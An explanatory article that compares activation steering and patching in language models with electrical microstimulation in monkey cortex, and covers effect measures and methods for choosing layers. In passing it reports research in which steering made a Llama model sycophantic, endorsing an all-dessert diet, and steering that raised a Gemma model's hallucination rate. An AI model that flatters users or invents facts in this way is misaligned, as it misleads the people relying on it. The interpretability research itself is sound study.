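# Where interventions on a model's internal activations change its behavior, and what brain microstimulation teaches about finding out

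## What does it mean to intervene at a site in a brain or in a model?

Neuroscientists and language model researchers both study how a system produces its behavior by changing the activity at one place inside it, keeping the input the same, and measuring the effect on the output. In a brain, the usual tool is electrical microstimulation, in which an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the tissue and passes small pulses of current, usually 5 to 100 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), to make nearby neurons fire. In a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the experimenter edits some of the numbers that the model computes between input and output. The site of an intervention is the electrode's position in a brain, or a layer, token position and component in a model (terms explained below).

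Interventions can test whether activity contributes to perception or behavior, which recording alone cannot do. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation of the visual cortex, point out that some neurons may carry information that later stages of the brain never use. Their firing would correlate with what an animal sees without contributing to it. A model's internal activations can likewise carry information that the model never uses.

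### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

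Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so each token position carries a running total from the bottom of the stack to the top. This total is called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory, where one layer can store something that a later layer uses. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an early model that appears often in this research, and 3,584 in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

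Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes which positions matter for the current token and copies information from them into that token's residual stream. It can draw only on the current and earlier positions. The MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. To produce a sentence, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

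### Two ways of editing an activation

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while the model runs, and leaves its trained weights alone. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and token position, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a coefficient. The size of α sets how hard the push is, and its sign sets which way the push goes. The remaining layers then process h′ in place of h.

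The vector v usually comes from a comparison. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. When they added a vector built from the word "weddings" at the best layer, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

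A single pair is a noisy basis for a vector, because two prompts differ in many ways at once. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question. One ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior of interest, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is then

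v = (mean of h over prompts that show the behavior) − (mean of h over prompts that show its opposite)

and whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. Suppose activations had only two entries, with group means of (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and with α = 1.5 an activation of (0, 5) becomes (3, 5). In a real case, Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and asked a Llama 2 model about a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal. With a coefficient of 2 the model called this a great idea; with −2 it declined to recommend the diet.

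Researchers can record v at one position and add it at another. Panickssery and colleagues recorded at the answer letter and added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols so that readers can tell which one an experiment varies. Researchers also choose a layer, typically by using a separate set of prompts, according to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026).

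The coefficient alone does not give the size of an intervention, which also depends on the length of the vector v that it multiplies. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, selected coefficients of 15 for a Qwen model and 10 for a Llama model, but the vectors they added had lengths of about 211 and 20. When they swapped a prompt for one with the same words but a different task to infer from them, the activation at the same site moved by a median of 2.7 in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama. A site's natural scale is the size of the activation change that an ordinary change of input produces there. Some methods, including the one in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), first rescale v to length one. The coefficient then gives the length of the added vector, but a reader still needs the natural scale to know whether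 that length is large.

Activation patching replaces an activation where steering adds to it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one key fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one.
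4. Measure how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change, and repeat for other sites.

Lincroft and colleagues took the layer 20 activation on the token "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the same layer of a run on a prompt about the Colosseum. The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". An experimenter can patch the whole residual stream at a position or a smaller component, such as the output of one attention head. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if the first prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, patching would locate where the model represents the language, not the landmark.

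A patched activation is one that the model produced on its own for some input. Steering may instead create a vector, h + αv, that no text would produce at that site.

### Electrodes, pulses and columns

In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) stimulated MT, a region of the visual cortex that handles motion, using settings typical of microstimulation in monkeys. Their electrode was an insulated tungsten wire that delivered a pulse train, a regular series of brief pulses of current. The train ran at 200 pulses per second and 20 microamperes for the one second during which the monkey watched a patch of moving dots. Each pulse consisted of 200 microseconds of negative current, a gap of 100 microseconds, and 200 microseconds of positive current. Experimenters use the positive phase to take back the charge that the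 negative phase delivered, because charge that builds up is toxic to neurons (*Behavioral and Electrophysiological Effects of Cortical Microstimulation Parameters*).

Researchers insert electrodes into the tissue because stimulation there takes less current, and a smaller current excites a smaller region. When surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the human visual cortex, patients report seeing a spot of light at 1 to 5 milliamperes. Cicmil and Krug put the threshold for a fine electrode inside the cortex at a tenth to a hundredth of that.

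Even so, no experimenter can pick out one neuron with a current. The method is informative because of how the cortex arranges its neurons. Most neurons in MT are tuned for direction, which means they fire most when something moves in one direction, the preferred direction, and less as the motion turns away from it. The tuning is broad. DeAngelis and Newsome report that 409 MT neurons kept at least half of their peak response over a range of directions that averaged 121 degrees. Neurons with similar preferred directions sit together in columns that run perpendicular to the surface of the cortex. A current that excites everything near the electrode's tip therefore excites mostly neurons with similar preferred directions, which is how experimenters, from 1990 on, could bias monkeys' judgments of motion toward a direction chosen in advance.

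Columns are small. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* describes a grid of 96 electrodes, roughly one per column, on a square of cortex 4 millimeters wide in the front of a monkey's brain. The electrode that delivers current can also record, so DeAngelis and Newsome could check the neurons' preferences every tenth of a millimeter before choosing a site.

### What corresponds to what

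Others have compared microstimulation to interventions in artificial networks. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, likened their manipulations of image-recognition networks to monkey experiments. They found that the networks' responses could also be described by a psychometric function, the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the proportion of choices of one kind. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) uses "in-silico microstimulation" to mean raising or lowering values in a brain scan that a language model then describes in words. Activation steering is more like microstimulation than that procedure is, because it changes a state partway through the computation rather than the model's input.

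The table sets the two side by side, with one experiment of each kind as an example.

| | Microstimulation | Example: DeAngelis and Newsome | Activation steering | Example: Panickssery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Electrode position | A direction column in MT | Layer and component | Residual stream at layer 13 |
| Strength | Current | 20 microamperes | Coefficient α | −1 or +1 |
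| Moment | Delivery time | The second in which the dots move | Token position | Every position after the prompt |
| Content | Tuning of the neurons near the tip | One direction of motion | Direction of v | Sycophancy, refusal and other behaviors |
| Input during the intervention | Stimulus | Moving dots | Prompt | A multiple-choice question |
| Comparison | Trials without current | A random half of all trials | Run without the vector | α = 0 |

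Patching has no row because microstimulation has no equivalent. An electrode can add activity to a column, but it cannot replace the column's activity with the pattern the same neurons showed on another trial.

### Where the correspondence fails

An experimenter who steers a model knows every entry of the added vector αv, while one who stimulates a brain knows the current but has to guess which neurons it activates. *Spatio-temporal activation patterns of neuronal population evoked by optostimulation* notes that electrical stimulation is unselective and acts especially on axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's output. An axon near the electrode tip may belong to a cell some distance away. Cicmil and Krug add that in visual areas beyond the first, clusters of directly connected neurons can lie more than 10 millimeters apart. In a model, the uncertainty begins after the vector is added.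 *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on what the following layers compute from the sum, and neither is clear from the vector alone.

Increasing the strength of an intervention also does different things in a model and a brain. A larger α lengthens the vector without changing its direction, whereas a larger current reaches more neurons, which may have other preferences. A negative α reverses the vector, but no microstimulation setting reliably reverses a column's contribution. The closest equivalent is to move the electrode to a column that prefers the opposite direction.

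Interventions on brains and models differ most in the role of physical location. Neurons that prefer upward motion are clustered together in MT, so microstimulation works there even though the current activates many neurons at once. A direction in activation space has no physical location. Models spread concepts over many neurons, and one neuron takes part in many concepts, so a steering vector generally has nonzero entries throughout its length. All the directions at a layer and token position share the same few thousand entries, and the order of those entries has no meaning. A steering vector therefore gets its specificity from the difference of means, whereas microstimulation gets it from the cortical column. This limits what an electrode can separate. Most MT neurons are also tuned for binocular disparity, the small offset between the two eyes' images that signals depth, so current at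 a given spot activates neurons that prefer a particular combination of direction and depth. Contrasting prompts can, at least in principle, hold one property constant and vary the other.

Time in a brain has two counterparts in a model. The passage of signals from one brain area to the next resembles the passage through layers, and the sequence of events in a trial resembles the order of tokens. Token position is therefore part of both the site and the timing of an intervention. Effects also spread differently in a model and a brain. An edit at layer 12 of the fifth token can influence layers 13 and above at that token and at later ones. It can influence lower layers only through the text, by changing a word that the model writes and then takes in as input. The cortex has no such one-way order. Cicmil and Krug describe a fast loop from the deep layers of the primary visual cortex to the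 thalamus and back, so activity can return to a stimulated site while the current is still on.

Finally, a model can repeat a trial exactly. If it always takes the most probable next token, any difference between outputs "is due to α alone", as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) puts it. That study still ran the model with α = 0, because the software that produced the original answers might have behaved slightly differently from the copy under test. A monkey is never in the same state for two trials, so experimenters mix stimulated and unstimulated trials at random and compare averages. Even the averages can drift, because the effects of microstimulation often wane over time, as DeAngelis and Newsome mention.

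The intervention can also change the animal. Cicmil and Krug recount an experiment in which Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect currents of 6 to 10 microamperes in the primary visual cortex. As the monkeys learned this, they became worse at detecting visual stimuli in the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons serve. Retraining with visual stimuli restored their vision there but made the currents harder to detect again.

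## How did microstimulation show that a site drives a decision?

By the late 1980s neuroscientists had two kinds of evidence that monkeys use area MT to judge motion, both described in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990). First, after a toxin destroyed a small part of MT, a monkey needed a motion signal three to eight times stronger than before to judge direction on the affected side of the visual field, but it could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes as well as before. Second, single MT neurons were about as sensitive to motion as the whole animal. For 76 percent of 60 neurons, the weakest motion that the neuron's firing could reliably signal was within a factor of two of the weakest motion that the monkey could judge.

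Neither result shows that a monkey's choice depends on which direction the neurons signal. The lesion might have removed a general source of excitation that another area needs, and later stages might not use the sensitive neurons. Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested the link directly in a 1990 paper and a longer 1992 paper with Murasugi. If activity in a column counts as evidence for its preferred direction, extra activity there should make the monkey choose that direction more often.

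### The random-dot experiments

The monkey kept its gaze on a central point while dots appeared for a second or two inside a circle off to one side. Each dot lasted only briefly before another replaced it. Some new dots, called correlated dots, appeared at a fixed distance and direction from the old ones, which created an impression of movement, and the rest appeared at random places. The percentage of correlated dots set the strength of the motion. At 100 percent the whole pattern drifted one way, and at 0 percent it had no overall direction. Then the dots vanished, two lights came on, and the monkey looked at the light that stood for the direction it had judged, earning a drink if it was correct.

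The experimenters recorded while advancing the electrode and accepted a site if the neurons kept the same preferred direction over at least 150 micrometers of travel. They chose a current of 10 microamperes because earlier work suggested that it directly activates neurons only within about 85 micrometers of the tip. They also fitted the task to each site. They placed the circle of dots over the neurons' receptive field, the region of the visual field where a stimulus changes their firing, and moved the dots at the neurons' preferred speed, either in the preferred direction or in the opposite one.

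On a random half of the trials, the electrode delivered 200 pulses per second for exactly as long as the dots were visible. Cicmil and Krug note that, with or without current, the monkey got its drink only if its choice matched the dots. The current carried no information about which choice would be rewarded, so a monkey gained nothing by following it.

Newsome and colleagues report on 62 sites in three monkeys. Microstimulation had a statistically significant effect on choices at 18 of 38 sites in one animal, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third, or 48 percent overall. At 29 of these 30 sites, it pushed choices toward the neurons' preferred direction. If pushes toward and away from that direction were equally likely, the chance of at least 29 going toward it would be about three in 100 million.

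Newsome and colleagues think it unlikely that the current simply pushed the eyes toward one of the lights without affecting the judgment of motion. They usually used the first acceptable site they found, whatever its preferred direction, so the eye movement that signaled the preferred direction differed from site to site. When they moved the dots outside the neurons' receptive field, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared, although the monkey was still reporting motion with its eyes. In one electrode track, two sites only 250 micrometers apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulation at the two sites biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

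### Reading the shift as equivalent evidence

The experimenters measured the size of the effect with logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several causes. Let x be the percentage of correlated dots, positive for motion in the preferred direction and negative for motion in the opposite one. Let S be 1 on trials with current and 0 on trials without. The probability P that the monkey chooses the preferred direction is then

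P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx + cS)))

The sum a + bx + cS is the log-odds of a preferred choice, or the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and is zero when both choices are equally likely. The constant a reflects any bias toward one light, b is how much each additional percent of correlated dots adds to the log-odds, and c is how much the current adds.

On a trial with current, the sum equals a + b(x + c/b). The current therefore changes choices exactly as much as an extra c/b percent of correlated dots would, and c/b is the equivalent evidence. On a graph, the psychometric function shifts left by c/b and keeps its shape.

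Suppose a monkey has no habit of favoring either light (a = 0), and that b = 0.1 and c = 0.77. The equivalent evidence is 0.77/0.1 = 7.7 percent correlated dots. The formula gives these shares of preferred choices:

| Correlated dots (x) | Without current | With current | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 12% | 23% | 11 |
| −7.7% | 32% | 50% | 18 |
| 0% | 50% | 68% | 18 |
| +7.7% | 68% | 82% | 14 |
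| +20% | 88% | 94% | 6 |

With current and no net motion, the monkey chooses the preferred direction 68 percent of the time, as often as it does without current when 7.7 percent of the dots move that way. To cancel the current's effect, 7.7 percent of the dots must move in the opposite direction. Newsome and colleagues measured a shift of 7.7 percent at one site and 20.1 percent at another.

The ratio depends on b as well as c. If the monkey were twice as sensitive to the dots, the same c would correspond to a shift of only 3.85 percent. A large shift can therefore mean that the current had a strong effect or that the monkey was not very sensitive to the dots, and a reader needs both b and c to tell which. The formula also assumes that b is the same with and without current. An experimenter can check this by adding a term dxS and testing whether d differs from zero. The assumption fails at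 much higher currents, which make the monkey's judgments worse overall.

### When the monkey can report any direction

With two lights, a monkey can report only two directions, even if it perceives motion in a direction between them. Nichols and Newsome removed that restriction in 2002. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* (Liu and Wang, 2008) describes their task. Dots appeared for one second inside a ring, and the monkey looked at the point on the ring that the dots had moved toward. The motion was easy to see, with 80 percent of the dots correlated.

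For many angles between the dots' direction and the site's preferred direction, the two combined roughly like an average. If each is drawn as an arrow whose length is its strength, a rightward arrow for the dots and an upward arrow half as long for the site combine into an arrow about 27 degrees above right. When the two directions were nearly opposite, one seemed to determine the monkey's report while the other lost its influence. The current could alter reports of even the strongest motion tested. It also had an effect when monkeys answered with a hand movement, which is further evidence that it wasn't directly moving the eyes.

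Liu and Wang reproduced both patterns in one simulated circuit of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. When the angle between the two directions was intermediate, the circuit's answer fell between them on some trials and matched one of them on others. The mean report could look like a compromise in either case, so an experimenter has to check the distribution of individual reports.

### Replacing a vibration with a current

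In the MT experiments, the current added to a stimulus that was already there. In 1998, Romo and colleagues used current to replace part of the stimulus. They trained monkeys to indicate whether the second of two vibrations on a fingertip had a higher or lower frequency than the first. They then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin. The monkeys reliably compared the frequency of the pulses with that of the vibration they had just felt, even though both frequencies changed from trial to trial.

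*Biological and bionic hands* (Bensmaia, 2015), a review of efforts to restore touch through brain stimulation, explains why this could work. Each cycle of a vibration evokes a burst of firing in these neurons, and so does each pulse of current. Bensmaia concludes that the timing of the bursts conveys the frequency. However, Romo and colleagues got almost identical results when they spaced the stimuli irregularly at the same average frequency. The monkeys therefore didn't need regular timing, and may have relied on the number of bursts in a given time.

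This experiment also measures how equivalent the current is to a natural stimulus, since the monkey compares the two directly. The experimenters could vary what the current conveyed by changing the pulse rate, whereas current at an MT site always favors the same direction. Bensmaia's group later ran a similar test for location, in which monkeys judged whether the second of two pokes on the hand was to the left or right of the first. On some trials, a current replaced one poke. The monkeys performed close to their eventual level on the first day of these mixed trials, too soon to have learned an arbitrary rule for each electrode.

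The current is equivalent to the vibration only in the quantity the monkey judges. Bensmaia calls microstimulation a blunt tool that makes neurons fire in unnatural synchrony, so a current can match a vibration in frequency and still feel quite different.

### Why a graded measure tells more than a count of changed answers

The number of answers an intervention changes is the simplest result to report, but it depends on how many trials were close calls. In the table above, the same current adds 18 percentage points to the share of preferred choices when the dots have no net motion and only 6 points when 20 percent of them move in the preferred direction. Newsome and colleagues counted 43 additional preferred choices at the site with the 7.7 percent shift and 118 at the site with the 20.1 percent shift. More trials, or a different mix of motion strengths, would have changed both counts without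 changing what the current did.

A count also cannot distinguish between two different effects. Suppose that, instead of adding evidence, the current forced the monkey to choose the preferred direction on about 37 percent of trials, regardless of how the dots moved. With no net motion, preferred choices would again rise from 50 to 68 percent. But with 20 percent of the dots moving in the opposite direction, the monkey would choose the preferred direction about 44 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent if the current added evidence. Distinguishing the two effects requires measurements at several stimulus strengths.

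The effect of an intervention can be even harder to see in accuracy. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model toward taking action and tested it on 600 requests, half of which called for an external tool. The share of requests on which it used a tool rose from 37 to 55 percent, but accuracy fell by only about three points. Many of the added tool calls were correct and many were mistaken, so their effects on accuracy largely canceled out.

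### Taking the same measure in a steered model

Researchers who steer language models often vary the strength of the intervention. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines "steerability" as the slope of a line fitted to the model's average preference for one of two answers at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

The preference is a logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, which equals the log-odds when only those two answers count. The slope therefore corresponds to c in the formula for the monkeys, but there is no counterpart to b for converting it into evidence. Because an average can hide prompts on which steering lowers the preference it should raise, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports the fraction of such prompts.

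To obtain b, an experimenter has to vary the evidence in the prompt. A prompt could list ten reviews of a restaurant and ask whether the restaurant is good, with x as the number of favorable reviews minus the number of unfavorable ones. The experimenter would run every prompt with and without the steering vector and fit the same formula, with S = 1 for the steered runs. If each unit of x adds 0.5 to the log-odds and steering adds 1.5, steering has the same effect as raising x by 3. This takes fewer runs than it would in a monkey, because the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated choices.

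Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, come close to this design. They asked a Llama model with eight billion parameters whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 example answers that fit a persona such as a narcissist. The number of examples, N, served as the evidence. With α as the steering coefficient, their model of the results is

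log-odds = a + cα + gN^p

where g sets the weight of the examples and p, when it is below 1, makes each further example count for less than the last. Predictions from this formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fit.

Because of the exponent, the number of examples needed to match a steering vector's effect depends on how many are already in the prompt. If p = 0.5, g = 1, c = 2 and α = 1, a prompt with 4 examples has an evidence term of √4 = 2. Steering raises the total to 4, which is √16, so the vector has the same effect as adding 12 examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, steering raises the total from 4 to 6, which is √36, so the same vector has the same effect as adding 20.

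Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked in only one or a few layers, and that the formula fitted averages better than individual responses. The formula also held only for a limited range of coefficients; *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds a decay term to a similar formula to cover large ones. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in the model's prior belief, whereas Newsome and colleagues interpret the shift in monkeys as a stronger sensory signal. Either change would add the same constant to the log-odds, so a good fit doesn't settle what the shift means.

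The measure also requires a model that responds to the amount of evidence. Dong and colleagues asked models whether it was wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and scored each case from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a steered copy of itself. The score at which its fitted curve crossed 50 percent "yes" moved from +2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in slope. Training the model to imitate a copy steered with a random vector of the same length moved that score by only 0.04.

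The size of this apparent effect, 4.4 units of equivalent evidence, means little here because the share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side across the models that Dong and colleagues examined. No model answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Dong and colleagues therefore use the crossing points only to determine which side of zero each model falls on and to rank the models. Newsome and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing motion strengths over which the monkey's accuracy rose from near chance to near perfect. An experimenter who steers a model can do the same by first measuring the unsteered curve and keeping only evidence to which the model responds gradually.

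## How do researchers search for an effective site?

An effective site has to meet two conditions, which *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* calls selectivity and efficacy. Selectivity means that activity at the site is related to the behavior, as direction tuning in MT is related to judging motion. Efficacy means that changing this activity has an effect elsewhere. An experimenter can establish selectivity by recording, but usually discovers efficacy by trial and error, stimulating one place after another until one works. The same conditions apply to a layer or an attention head in a language model, and many search methods measure only one of them.

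### Recording before stimulating

In MT, experimenters choose the site from recordings, as Newsome and colleagues did. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* describes a stricter version of their procedure. The neurons' preferences for both direction and disparity had to stay the same over at least 300 micrometers of the electrode's track, twice what Newsome and colleagues required. The experimenters then pulled the electrode back to the middle of that stretch and measured the tuning again. This left at least 150 micrometers of similarly tuned tissue on either side of the tip, and a current of 10 microamperes probably doesn't directly activate neurons farther away than that. But the recordings cover only the electrode's track, so neurons beside it may have other preferences.

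Researchers following this procedure never use the effect of the current to choose the site, so the 48 percent success rate that Newsome and colleagues reported estimates how often stimulation works at a site with stable tuning. If they had moved the electrode until the monkey's choices shifted and reported only the last position, the rate would have been uninformative.

### Rehearsing the experiment in a simulated cortex

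The method works well in MT because experimenters know which property to test. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which handles objects and faces, respond to complicated combinations of shapes that no short list of stimuli can cover. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used an artificial neural network to choose both the stimulation sites and the images for two macaque monkeys.

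Their network was topographic, which means that its units lie on a sheet, as neurons do in the cortex. During training, a penalty pushed units that were close together on the sheet to respond to images in similar ways. A simulated current could then excite a patch of similar units, as a real current excites a patch of similar neurons. The search had five steps:

1. Show the monkey 4,000 computer-generated images and record the responses at each implanted electrode.
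2. Place a simulated grid of 64 electrodes on the network's sheet, and shift and turn it until its responses to the images match the recorded ones as closely as possible.
3. For each site, generate series of seven images that run smoothly from one that should lower the site's response to one that should raise it.
4. Simulate stimulation at the site and calculate how much the network's psychometric function moves.
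5. Stimulate the monkey at the sites, and with the images, for which the simulation predicts the largest shifts.

In the task, the monkey saw an image from a series and chose which of the two end images the image resembled more. Mehrer and colleagues measured the shift in its choices as the area under the psychometric function with current minus the area without current.

In the first experiment, predicted and observed shifts correlated at r = 0.53 across both animals (p = 0.0012), and at 0.58 and 0.53 in the two animals separately. The predictions accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in observed shifts across combinations of site and images. However, the current did not significantly shift choices toward the intended image on average across these combinations.

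For the second experiment, Mehrer and colleagues allowed candidate sites to lie 1.2 millimeters apart instead of 1.6, which gave them more sites to choose from. By then the signal from one monkey's electrodes had deteriorated, so they could test only the other. This time the current did shift choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and observed shifts fell to 0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

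Each experiment therefore succeeded on the measure where the other failed. The evidence for an overall shift is also weak, because it comes from one of two attempts. Even if stimulation had no effect, two tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result almost 10 percent of the time. Mehrer and colleagues also did not stimulate randomly chosen sites with randomly chosen image series, a comparison they name as a next step. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the simulation contributed. The image series already followed each site's recorded tuning, and in MT a match between stimulus and tuning is enough to bias choices at about half the sites.

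### Predicting efficacy from a resting brain

*Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* studies a region where recordings are a poor guide to what stimulation will do, because tuning in the prefrontal cortex is complex and changes from task to task. The experimenters asked whether they could use a monkey's spontaneous activity, recorded while it sat awake in the dark, to predict which electrodes would influence which others when stimulated.

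If activity at electrode A drives activity at electrode B, then B's recent history contains traces of what A did, and the experimenters can use it to reconstruct A's activity. If B does not drive A, they cannot reconstruct B's activity from A's in the same way. They describe B's recent history as a list of its values at regular intervals and measure how well the reconstruction correlates with A's real activity. They call the result causal flow. In a simulation where three units drove a hundred others and received no input from them, the method recovered the direction of influence.

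They then delivered 15 microamperes for 120 milliseconds through single electrodes and compared activity across the array before and after. Activity changed more at electrodes that, at rest, had received significant causal flow from the stimulated electrode. Causal flow and activity change are both greater near the stimulated electrode, but the relation between them remained after the experimenters controlled for distance. Causal flow also predicted the effects better than two common alternatives, Granger causality and transfer entropy.

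The effect here is on neural activity. The monkeys had no task, and the experimenters kept the current well below the level that evokes eye movements. An electrode with strong causal flow is a good candidate for changing activity in the surrounding cortex, but whether it would change a decision depends on the function of that activity.

### Tracing, probing and sweeping in a model

Language model researchers developed three main ways of searching, and each of them can cover every candidate site of a given kind.

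In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2-XL the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded all its activations. They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which obscured the subject and made "Seattle" improbable. They repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the original activation at one layer and token position, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt requires 480 of these runs. Restoration had the largest effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. These results don't by themselves establish the best place to edit a fact.

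For each attention head in a model, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true or false. They ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on answers not used in training, then pushed the outputs of the best heads in the "true" direction during generation. A Llama model with seven billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the ranking covers 1,024 sites. As in the MT search, the experimenter picks sites by what their activity distinguishes and then intervenes.

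Researchers have since used probes to choose layers as well. *From Behavior to Mechanism* examined why a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered some requests but asked a clarifying question in response to others. A probe predicted which it would do from the activation just before the response began. The probe's accuracy rose from 63 percent at the lowest layer to between 83 and 87 percent from layer 36 to layer 76 (chance is 50 percent). The experimenter built the steering vector at layer 40, which is within this range and has half of the model's 80 layers after it. On requests not used to build the vector, the model asked clarifying questions 0 percent of the time at the most negative coefficient and 86 percent of the time at the most positive.

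The third method, a layer sweep, tests steering at each candidate layer instead of relying on indirect evidence. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied five behaviors. For each one, they built one vector per layer from 300 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. They tried five coefficients at each of 22 layers on 50 separate validation questions, then measured the most accurate of the 110 combinations on 50 further test questions. In a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, steering with the chosen combination raised the share of answers that prefer a small immediate reward to a larger later one from 24 to 98 percent.

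### Shortcuts to a good layer

A sweep measures efficacy directly, but researchers have to repeat it for every behavior and model. If the output is free text, a person or program also has to grade every response. Several recent studies therefore look for a quantity that is easier to measure and peaks at the same layer as efficacy.

Hundia and colleagues use d′, a measure of how well two groups of values separate. They draw a line through the mean activation of the answers that show the behavior and the mean of those that do not, and give every activation a coordinate κ along this line. They scale κ so that the two means lie at +1 and −1. Then

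d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √((var(κ₊) + var(κ₋))/2)

where κ₊ and κ₋ are the coordinates of the two groups. Because of the scaling, the numerator is always 2. If the coordinates in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4; if the standard deviation is 1, the groups overlap more and d′ is 2. The calculation needs only the activations that went into the steering vector, so it adds no runs of the model.

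Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83 percent of the improvement that the full sweep found, with 5 runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers, with 15 runs, achieved 97 percent. The method did worst on hallucination, or making things up. In the Gemma model, the top three layers raised the hallucination rate from 32 to 76 percent, while the full sweep found a layer that raised it to 96 percent.

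d′ measures selectivity, and its success here depended partly on which layers were searched. Hundia and colleagues considered only layers 10 to 31, because earlier studies had found that steering works poorly outside the middle of a model. A measure of separation might not have excluded the lower layers by itself. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that classified activations with more than 93 percent accuracy at all 26 layers of a small Gemma model, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

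Billa's own measure takes the model's output into account. It uses the logit lens, a technique that takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts a vector into a score for every token. The measure is the proportion of prompts for which the correct answer already has the highest score at that layer. Billa compared it with an exhaustive search on five kinds of prompt, such as sums and opposites. For four of them, steering at the layer with the highest proportion gave at least 99.7 percent of the best layer's effect. For geography, the measure selected layer 25, but the best was layer 22, and steering at layer 25 gave only 0.1 percent of the best layer's effect.

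Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, worked less well on these factual prompts. When Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, steering at layer 13 of the Gemma model had no effect, while steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". But in another model, a middle layer separated requests that call for refusal from those that don't, and steering there worked. The best depth seems to depend on whether the target is a particular next word or a broader way of responding.

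For broader traits, an ordinary prompt may show where to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. At each layer, they separated the change accumulated from earlier layers from the change the layer itself added by drawing on the instruction. To measure this local contribution, they passed the instructed activations into the layer but replaced those of the instruction's own tokens with uninstructed ones, then took the difference between the resulting output and the layer's normal output.

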